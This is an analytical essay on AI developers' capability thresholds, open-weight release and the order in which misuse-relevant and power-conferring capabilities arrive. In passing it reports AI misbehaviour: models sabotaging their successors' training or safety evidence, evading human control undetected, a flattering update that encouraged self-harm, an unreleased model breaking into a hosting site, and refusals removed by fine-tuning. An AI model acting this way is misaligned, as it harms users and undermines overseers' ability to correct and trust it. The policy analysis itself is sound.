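# Misuse-based release thresholds and the AI capabilities that confer power

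## Model weights, release thresholds and the question of order

Companies that develop large AI models rely heavily on misuse tests to decide who may use each new model and in what form. These tests check whether the model could help an outsider build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. But a model can also make its holder powerful without being misused in these ways. A model that can do the work of AI researchers or the desk work of a whole company, or persuade people better than other people can, might give whoever controls it a large economic or political lead. These abilities partly differ from the ones that misuse tests measure, and the two sets may not arrive at the same time. The order matters because many people hope that freely downloadable models will keep a handful of companies or governments from monopolising AI, and misuse tests may lead companies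 never to release the strongest of those models.

### Weights and what release means

A model's weights, which a developer can release or hold back, are in practice a large file of numbers. The model uses them in a long series of calculations that turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. During training, the developer runs vast quantities of text or other examples through the model and adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs improve. Training is expensive, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

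Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. Some open models run on a personal device and others need specialised hardware, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). Anyone who can run the model this way can also fine-tune it with enough computing power, which means training it a little further on their own examples. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that studied open models for the White House, found that customising a model typically takes far less knowledge and computing power than training a new one.

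Developers of frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time, released or not, mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Customers use a model through a website or connect their own software to it through an API (a programming interface). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the service, but in each case the customer never receives the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models open source, which somewhat overstates their openness. Developers usually keep the training data and much of the code to themselves, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), so a downloader can run and alter the model but can't reproduce it from scratch.

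A developer that sells access to a model can filter requests and answers, check who its customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer loses most of this control when someone downloads the model, because anyone running it themselves can easily switch off a filter that sits outside it. Refusals trained into the weights are not much harder to remove. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a small number of harmful training examples can undo them, and the model will write those examples on request.

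A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has released the weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. An update to GPT-4o, a closed model, proved after release to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. It could publish a better version, but nobody would have to install it. Hosting sites can take a file down, which will stop casual users, but anyone who has a copy can pass it on. The NTIA recounts that the French company Mistral published one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party could control it. A developer with doubts therefore has a reason to keep a model closed at first, since it can always release the weights later.

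### How an if-then threshold works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one. Most of these policies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many also cover automated AI research. The UK government announced that sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul had promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

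Most frameworks work through if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be ready, and the developer delays release, or even development, until they are. In its worked example, the capability is advising a malicious person, back and forth, until that person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting this advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer who can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

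It is hard to find out whether a model has reached the "if". Testers want to measure uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of success compared with the tools they would otherwise have. The ideal trial would recruit determined people with no relevant expertise, give half of them the model and the other half only search engines and textbooks, and compare how many in each group made a weapon. Nobody will run this trial, because a participant might succeed. Testers can substitute a harmless microbe that poses similar laboratory problems, but such trials are slow and expensive, and the usual test is a set of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is probably far from the threshold, but the developer learns rather little if it does well. Some companies therefore leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest that the threshold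 is near.

A developer who keeps the commitment in the Carnegie example can't publish the weights of a model that has crossed this kind of threshold, even though the commitment doesn't explicitly forbid open release. Anyone, including terrorists, could obtain the published weights and remove the model's refusals.

A developer could try to get around this by removing the relevant material from the training data, so that the published model never has the dangerous ability. Tse and colleagues count this among the most durable defences, because fine-tuning can't restore knowledge the model never had. But they note that a user can still supply the missing information while the model is running, for instance by connecting it to a search tool.

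### The counterweight argument

Advocates of open weights point to several benefits, including cheaper research and better privacy. Their counterweight argument, which bears on the question of order, is that openly available weights limit the power of the few who control the best closed models. Suppose three companies own the only good models. Everyone else has to rent, and the owners can raise the price, turn away customers they dislike or keep the best model for their own use. If a model almost as good is free to download, nobody can cut its users off, and the owners' advantage shrinks to the difference between their best model and the free one.

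The view that open models spread power has official support. The NTIA concluded that they "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". Even in a document about the risks of open weights, Tse and colleagues list the diffusion of power among the benefits. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI that US enterprises use through APIs in production, though its author works for Reflection, which develops open models. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* makes a more political case, presenting open models as a tool that activists need against authoritarian governments.

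CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. Only a few companies can afford to train a capable model from scratch, so everyone else depends on one of them choosing to publish. The publisher also keeps most of the know-how. CSET concludes that open weights don't guarantee a balance of power on their own and that established companies may even use them to strengthen their position. This seems right, and it shows that the counterweight argument relies on continued publication. A downloader gets today's model but not the means of making the next one, so if publication stops while the best models keep improving, the downloaded model becomes less useful as a counterweight every month.

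### M, P and L

Three quantities are enough to describe the problem. *M* is the date on which the frontier crosses a misuse threshold. *P* is the date on which the frontier confers decisive advantage, roughly a lead large enough for its holder to override the resistance of all rivals. *L* is the lag between a capability appearing at the frontier and appearing in an open-weight model. One way to measure *L* is to compare when closed and open models first manage tasks of a certain length. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates *L* at about 4.4 months by this method.

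*M* depends on the threshold for open release, which may be stricter than the one for a hosted service. Tse and colleagues argue that it should be, because a publisher can't rely on filters or monitoring. A stricter threshold makes *M* earlier, as do buffers in testing, and neither affects *P*.

*F(t)* is the capability of the frontier at time *t*. With no thresholds, the best open model at time *t* has capability *F(t − L)*, the frontier's capability one lag earlier. With a threshold that every developer obeys, the best open model's capability is either *F(t − L)* or just below *F(M)*, whichever is lower. In an invented example, the frontier starts at zero and gains one unit of capability a month, and *L* is six months.

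| Order | Gap between frontier and open models at *P* | When open models reach the level of *P* | Where open models stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* in month 12, *P* in month 30 | 18 units | Never | Just short of 12 units, in month 18 |
| *P* in month 12, *M* in month 30 | 6 units | Month 18 | Just short of 30 units, in month 36 |
| Both in month 12 | 6 units | Never | Just short of 12 units, in month 18 |

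If *M* comes first, open models are not affected immediately, because they are six months behind and still working through capabilities that the frontier passed before *M*. They stop improving at *M + L*, while the frontier continues to advance. At *P*, the gap is the frontier's gain since *M*, or *F(P) − F(M)*, which here is three times the ordinary lag. If *P* follows *M* by less than *L*, the gap at *P* is still the ordinary one, because open models have not yet reached the limit. They will still reach it before they get to the level of *P*, so a threshold that comes even a week before *P* keeps open models from reaching that level for as long as developers obey it.

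If *P* comes first, only the leader has the capability that confers power for about *L*. After that, anyone with the hardware can run a model as capable as the one that conferred the advantage, though the leader is still six units ahead. Whether the open model works as a counterweight depends on what the leader managed to do in those months, and on whether power comes from having a certain capability or from having more of it than others. Any counterweight is also temporary, because open models stop advancing in this case too, at *M + L*. They therefore spend *M − P* (18 months in the example) advancing above the level of *P* before the leader starts to pull away.

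That stretch is the window in which a model is capable enough to confer power and still safe enough to publish. If *M* and *P* coincide, there is no window. This case is easy to misread because the gap on the day of *P* is six units, the same as when *P* comes first, so a measurement taken that day would look reassuring. The difference appears only one lag later, when open models stop just below the level that confers power.

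The scheme assumes that developers obey the thresholds and that *P* is a single date. Both assumptions are doubtful. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Since nobody can take back a download, one such company is enough to move open models past *M*. A lead might also build up gradually, or arrive in the economy long before it arrives in military affairs, in which case part of *P* could fall before *M* and the rest after it.

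## What developers' thresholds cover

Whether *M* comes before *P* depends partly on which capabilities developers have set thresholds for. A developer could set one for every capability that confers power, and a single policy would then cover both dates. The published policies come close to this for automated AI research. They contain much less on persuasion and set no threshold for cognitive labour, meaning office and professional work that a model does in place of people.

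### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026. The July version, 3.4, contains four capability thresholds, two of them about chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. It crosses the higher one if it can substitute for a type of specialist that numbers perhaps a few hundred worldwide. A well-funded team could then develop a new weapon, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of these specialists.

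Another threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage the work of organisations that rely heavily on them. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with evidence about its own safety. This isn't a misuse threshold, because the sabotage could happen without any outside user doing anything wrong.

Only the threshold for automated research mentions power. It applies to AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because this is easier to assess and partly because faster AI research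 could quickly lead to the other threats.

Anthropic's policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, Anthropic wrote at the time that cyber operations "require significant investigation". The policy could still cover cyberattacks indirectly. Once a model can automate research, Anthropic recommends that its developer show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes much more likely to cause catastrophic harm by any means. Anthropic can also restrict a model on grounds that the policy doesn't cover.

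Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies might set the pace. Most of the demanding requirements are now recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally.

Anthropic makes a firmer commitment for the case where it is far ahead. If it has or is about to have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A lead can trigger a delay only because it gives Anthropic time to wait, not because Anthropic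 treats its own advantage as a risk to contain.

### When AI research counts as automated

A model crosses the automated-research threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation, not just more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further acceleration looks likely if the trend continues.

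Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. Suppose that in an ordinary year a developer trains with three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit. Together these amount to a 9-fold gain. At double the rate, the developer makes two years of progress in one, and since gains multiply, the yearly gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. More generally, if the ordinary yearly gain is *g*, progress at *k* times the ordinary rate gives a yearly gain of *g* to the power *k*.

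Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, which refers to overall progress. People who write code twice as fast won't get results twice as fast if their experiments have to queue for computing power. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its change notes that the February wording could have meant either productivity or overall progress, and it clarified this in April.

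The July version settled a harder case, in which AI tools only keep progress at its usual pace. For example, if the easy ideas ran out, the yearly gain without AI tools might fall from 9-fold to 3-fold. Progress would then be half as fast, because a 9-fold gain would take two years instead of one. If AI tools brought the yearly gain back up to 9-fold, they would double the rate of progress compared with a world without them. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend would give no particular reason to expect acceleration.

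That is reasonable for catching the start of runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic says is the threshold's purpose, but it works less well as a measure of power. If the company in this example has the tools and its rivals do not, it gains 9-fold a year while they gain 3-fold, and after two years its lead over them is nine times as large. A company could build a large lead this way without crossing the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing a prospectus filed in November, that Anthropic has since declared the threshold met based on what it expects from future models.

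Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious research on security, comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and outside review of its risk reports. The recommendations for the industry go further and include controls that would let a developer stop its own employees, including the chief executive, from getting around its rules on use. Here Anthropic treats the people who run an AI company as a possible danger, which is rare in a safety framework. But the controls are meant to prevent catastrophic harm, so a chief executive who used the model to take over one market after another would probably not violate them.

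### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing kind of risk and Critical if it creates a new kind with no ready precedent. OpenAI generally needs adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

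| Domain | Developer and level | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Filters on requests and answers, exemptions only for trusted users, security controls |
| | OpenAI, High | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Misuse safeguards before external release, security controls |
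| Novel biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic | Replaces scarce, world-leading specialists | Similar protections over a wider range of uses, advice to policymakers |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological agent without human intervention | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic | None | Nothing specific |
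| | OpenAI, High | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically | Misuse safeguards before external release, misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use, security controls |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal | Halt to development, as above |
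| Automated AI research | Anthropic | Could replace all research staff within five times the cost, or progress doubles | Security research, logging, behaviour tests, outside review |
| | OpenAI, High | Equivalent to a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Security controls |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Halt to development, as above |
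| Sabotage by the AI system | Anthropic | Trusted systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage | Regular public reports on capabilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| | OpenAI | No level of its own, only areas for further research | Extra safeguards report if the model is High or Critical elsewhere |

OpenAI and Anthropic set very different thresholds for full automation of research. OpenAI's example of Critical self-improvement is an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3, made in about four weeks. That is five times the 2024 rate, whereas Anthropic's test requires a doubling. At five times the rate, the 9-fold yearly gain in Anthropic's example would become a gain of 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. The comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines, but a developer could pass Anthropic's threshold long before reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold.

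OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is easier to reach, but it triggers only security controls, which protect the model's weights. Customers may use a model that is High only in self-improvement for AI research as much as they like. A High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires OpenAI to limit what customers can do as well as protect the weights. OpenAI describes the High level for self-improvement as the point by which it should have made significant progress on the safety and security work it will need at Critical.

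In biology, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic judges help with novel weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a model can still meet the threshold even if free models already offer the same help. A moving baseline would have delayed *M* each time somebody published a stronger model.

OpenAI may soon replace its text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced a rewrite on August 18, after it concluded that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity and after another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. As of September 28, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI kept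 using its old levels in the meantime, rating GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity but releasing it broadly (OpenAI, 2026). A Critical rating evidently doesn't rule out a hosted release once OpenAI is satisfied with its safeguards.

### Why gradual advantage fails OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
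- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost or with such limited means, using the tools of around 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it.

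To see how these criteria apply to economic power, suppose a company uses its best model as a workforce. It undercuts the firms in one industry after another, spends the profits on computing power, and after six years controls a tenth of a large country's economy. The causal path is plausible, but it isn't clear that the company has caused any economic damage in OpenAI's sense, because it has gained what its rivals lost and its customers may be better off every year. A test of the model also couldn't show in advance how much of the economy the company will take over. Monopolies are much older than AI, although one on this scale might count as net new.

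The last criterion requires a risk to be instantaneous or irremediable. Six years of growth is not instantaneous. It might be irremediable if by the end neither competitors nor the government could do anything about it, which is roughly what decisive advantage means. But until quite late in the process, a government could still tax the company, regulate it or break it up. The risk doesn't meet the criterion while such remedies exist, and by the time it clearly does, it is too late to decide whether to release the model.

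OpenAI's criteria suit a company that has to decide before each launch whether a particular model could cause a particular disaster, so OpenAI may not have designed them to leave power out. Self-improvement meets the criteria because OpenAI describes the danger as an acceleration that is hard to track and could outpace oversight so far that people lose control of the AI system. OpenAI's description of this risk doesn't include competitors or countries falling behind.

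### Persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion, a capability that had more to do with power. The first version of its framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to December 18, 2023, listed it alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The top level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and OpenAI warned that such a model could help someone control nation states and interfere with democracies.

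OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. Its main stated reasons were that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of its problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its other rules, which prohibit customers from using its products to manipulate political views or for political campaigning and lobbying. It also investigates influence operations and supports standards for labelling where content comes from.

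One critic, Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that OpenAI was making a mistake by relaxing its approach when language models were becoming more persuasive. OpenAI's position has some merit, because the harm done by a propaganda campaign depends heavily on who runs it and who is listening, and a test before launch reveals neither. But rules on use work only while OpenAI can see what customers are doing. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can ignore the rules, and a developer that relies on them has no threshold that would rule out publishing the weights of a highly persuasive model. The rules also apply only to customers, so they wouldn't restrict a company that used its own persuasive models for political ends.

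OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it announced on May 28, 2026 to show how it meets new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for OpenAI's own approach. The new framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons. It sets three tiers for each risk except manipulation, because OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release, which doesn't help with open-weight models, will often work better than testing beforehand.

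### Other developers

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for manipulation, which a model reaches if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. DeepMind classes this as misuse, along with weapons and cyberattacks. The framework also sets thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. This is easier to meet than Anthropic's replacement test in that automating a single team is enough, but its cost limit is stricter, since Anthropic would accept a model that cost five times as much as its staff.

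Meta's framework of February 2025 is closer to a pure misuse policy. It has thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for persuasion or automated research. Under the framework, Meta does not release a model it rates High risk and stops developing one it rates Critical. The rule may be this direct because Meta published the weights of its main models at the time. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's framework for its own five criteria.

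xAI, the developer of Grok, covered malicious use and loss of control in its framework of August 2025. For weapons, its main test was whether the model answered fewer than one in twenty forbidden questions. This measures how often a model complies and not what it is able to do, so a good score means little for an open-weight model.

In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control and large-scale persuasion. Only some developers' frameworks set a threshold for persuasion, and the developers that set one are worried about the harm manipulation does to people, not the influence someone gains by it.

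### How the laws define catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) counts a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's control. These figures are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the single-incident requirement excludes gradual economic advantage even more firmly than OpenAI's criteria do, and property damage doesn't include business lost to a better competitor.

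New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, again through weapons of mass destruction or crimes that a model commits largely on its own. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

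The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists the four risks that OpenAI adopted for its legal framework. It also gives examples of wider risks for developers to consider, including threats to economic security and the concentration of power. This goes further than the American laws. But developers must assess the four listed risks in every case, while they have to assess a wider risk only if they decide it is serious enough.

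OpenAI's legal framework treats automated research, and very capable models in general, as a loss-of-control risk. Its top tier is a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and might evade human control without anyone being able to detect it. OpenAI includes such a model because of the risk it poses to its owner, although it would also be worth an enormous amount to that owner.

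### Which thresholds reach the weights

Few of these texts address publishing weights as directly as Meta's does. OpenAI counts publishing an existing model's weights as a significant change that can require a new assessment, and it expects testers to fine-tune such a model as an attacker might. It also lists three ways a developer can argue that a model is safe against malicious users: the model robustly refuses, the developer monitors use, or only trustworthy people have access. None of these arguments holds once the weights are public, so in practice the weights of a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity stay private.

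OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. One open release without such safeguards could therefore loosen OpenAI's threshold, though it is hard to see how OpenAI could publish its own weights in response and still be more protective.

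Anthropic asks developers to show that the theft of a model's weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. It has no clause on open release, but publishing the weights gives everyone the same access a thief would gain. This reasoning applies to known weapons, and more strongly to automated research, where Anthropic thinks security should withstand even well-resourced attackers with state backing. OpenAI's security controls for High self-improvement also weigh against open release, since publishing the weights would defeat the purpose of protecting them from theft.

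Developers who follow an automated-research threshold therefore keep weights private, much as they would under a misuse threshold. If automated research confers power, they would stop publishing weights at about *P*, even if their models were still useless to a terrorist. This would remove most of the window that otherwise opens when *P* comes before *M*.

The rules that mention release, in the companies' frameworks and in the harms that the laws describe, are largely about weapons and cyberattacks, so it is accurate to call them mostly misuse-based. That description is less accurate for the frameworks as a whole, because two of Anthropic's four thresholds and one of OpenAI's three tracked areas concern something else. The distinction hardly matters for cognitive labour. A model that could do most of a country's office work, but was poor at AI research and no help with weapons or hacking,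 would cross none of the thresholds in Anthropic's or OpenAI's main framework, and either company could publish its weights immediately.

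## The view that misuse limits withdraw open models too early

Many supporters of open weights worry more that modest models will cross the misuse thresholds than that powerful ones will stay below them. They expect a model to be able to help a terrorist long before it can help anyone dominate an economy (in the earlier scheme, *M* would come well before *P*), so developers would stop publishing weights while the best models were still fairly weak.

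### The argument from early withholding

Supporters usually make only part of this argument at a time. In full, it needs six premises:

1. Misuse thresholds describe what one person or a small group could do with a model, so a model crosses them at a modest level of general ability, well before any model confers decisive advantage.
2. Developers withhold the weights of any model that crosses a misuse threshold, and of every stronger model after it.
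3. Without these thresholds, some developers would keep publishing models close to the frontier.
4. The frontier keeps advancing, and outsiders can't make up the difference by training their own models or by renting access.
5. Published weights near the frontier are an important check on the few who control the best closed models.
6. Losing this check would do more harm than the misuse that the thresholds prevent.

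If the first four premises are true, everyone outside a few companies stays at roughly the level of *M* while frontier models keep improving. Adding premise 5 implies that the counterweight is lost before anyone needs it. Premise 6 is needed to conclude that the thresholds are too early rather than just early.

The case for premise 1 is that one person with few resources can do great damage with some weapons, because a virus spreads on its own and malicious software can copy itself. A model might therefore become dangerous once it can talk somebody through a few difficult laboratory steps. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold requires only that a model significantly help someone with, for example, a science degree. By contrast, a model would probably have to do many different jobs well to confer decisive advantage. Premise 1 looks weaker for cyberattacks. OpenAI's Critical level describes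 a model that breaks into many hardened systems unaided. That takes considerable ability, and a model that good with software may be close to automating AI research.

Withholding a model can have irreversible effects, just as releasing it can. Developers can always publish the weights later, but that won't undo any decisive advantage somebody gained while the weights were private.

### Why renting is not enough

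*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the fullest case about what outsiders would lose. It argues that AI companies are converging on "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge", citing OpenAI and Meta. The commentary calls the likely result digital feudalism, in which workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to automate their work but "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies".

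Renting has drawbacks that a lower price wouldn't fix, which supports premise 4. A customer can't inspect a closed model for backdoors or hidden faults. The customer also has to trust the owner's promises about privacy, whereas someone who runs a model on their own machines doesn't have to send its developer any data. Finally, the customer can adapt the model only as far as the owner allows. Adaptation is popular. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

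Developers might withhold weights, as premise 2 predicts, even if no law banned open release. The author notes that several American states have tried to make frontier developers more liable for what other people do with their models, often with exemptions for cheap models. An open model could lose its exemption just as it becomes competitive. A company can reduce the legal risk by hosting its model and controlling who uses it, which it can't do once it publishes the weights.

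The author's main complaint, though, is that restrictions come before the evidence justifies them, not that they come before models confer power. In August 2025 the author wrote that "even the best models currently offer bad actors only negligible advantages". Better tests would settle this complaint, but they wouldn't help someone who accepts premise 1, because an accurate test would confirm that the model was dangerous and that its weights should stay private. The complaint is also weaker for cyberattacks now that OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, so the case against early withholding now depends more on the order of *M* and *P*.

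### The July 2026 letter

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for programming web interfaces, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. On July 24, a group of technology companies published an open letter against restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

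By August 3, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined after the launch, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline.

The signatories argue that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and that open weights increase competition because many organisations can build on them. They warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure, and they ask policymakers to keep "the frontier plural by avoiding premature restrictions on open models". They concede that developers lose control of published weights, but reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Their argument supports premises 5 and 6, although they write mostly about commercial concentration, including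 prices, lock-in and rivalry between suppliers, and not about a company that could override everyone else.

The letter gives weaker support to premise 3. The signatories ask for the freedom to publish but don't promise to use it. Google and OpenAI still depend on selling access to closed models, and OpenAI's framework would in practice keep the weights of its most dangerous models private whatever the government did. Many signatories also stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that people run them on, and cloud companies rent those chips out. Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest "from all sides" has largely taken over the debate. The number of signatures is poor evidence for any of the premises.

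### States that depend on open models

Governments have particular reason to want their own weights, because a foreign government could cut off their access to a hosted model. Scanlon and Chilukuri report in CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) that countries increasingly see open-weight models as the most practical way to avoid depending on one supplier. Some also fear that American technology companies have "kill switches".

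In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Lawfare, a law and policy site, reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the government acted, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published one built on Qwen a day later. Training a model takes longer than that, so the shutdown can at most have affected the timing and marketing of these releases. But it gave buyers a concrete reason to want a model that the US government couldn't shut off.

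There is also evidence that open models already weaken a dominant supplier. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US commission that cheap Chinese open models undercut American AI services and reduce US leverage. This supports premise 5, at least for economic power. A sceptical essay on Lawfare compares the models to the subsidised telecoms equipment China once supplied to poorer countries. Free weights are useless without the technology around them, so a country that adopts them may exchange one dependency for another.

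Countries that rely on Chinese models also depend on Beijing to keep allowing their release. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreign customers could still use models containing restricted technology through an API, but deploying them overseas, including on customers' own servers, would be subject to the controls. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Chilukuri sees the draft as a potential shift in China's longstanding support for open-weight models.

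China has not yet stopped open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But the government is making clear that it can stop such releases, Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect a tiered system in which developers can release basic capabilities freely, frontier ones need a security review, and the most sensitive models are limited to domestic use. Other countries would then stay below the frontier, much as the argument predicts, though partly because of China's rivalry with the United States and not only because of misuse.

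Scanlon and Chilukuri recommend that the United States sell its best models as closed services to trusted countries and offer open models to countries that will accept lower performance in return for control. The government would promote an open model only if it had passed rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities. This resembles the arrangement that the AI Frontiers article calls feudal. It would protect a country from losing access altogether, but the country could still fall further and further behind its supplier.

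### Whether publication would continue anyway

Premise 3 may be the weakest of the six, because companies have reasons to stop publishing that have nothing to do with misuse. *Open Weight Durability* (2026), a blog post, argues that open releases almost certainly don't pay for themselves. It attributes these releases to overinvestment in AI, the prestige of open development, lax regulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else. A Chinese company that overtook those two would probably keep its weights private.

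The AI Frontiers article concedes that even companies willing to share frontier models may do so only for a time. Open models might then fall behind at about the point where they became valuable enough to matter, even without misuse limits. In that case, relaxing the limits would preserve less of the counterweight than its proponents assume.

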